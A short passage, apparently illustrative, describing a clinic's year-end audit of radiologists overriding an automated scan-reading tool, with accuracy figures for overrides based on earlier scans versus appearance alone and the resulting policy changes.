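At the end of the year, the clinic reviews all its disagreements and a random sample of cases in which everyone agreed. Overrides based on an earlier scan were right 40 times out of 60. When radiologists could cite only the look of the spot, their first readings were right 3 times out of 27, and today's patient was one of the three. The clinic continues to allow overrides based on earlier scans and asks the supplier to make the next version take those scans into account. It keeps sending the other disagreements for an MRI scan, and it gives each radiologist her own figures.
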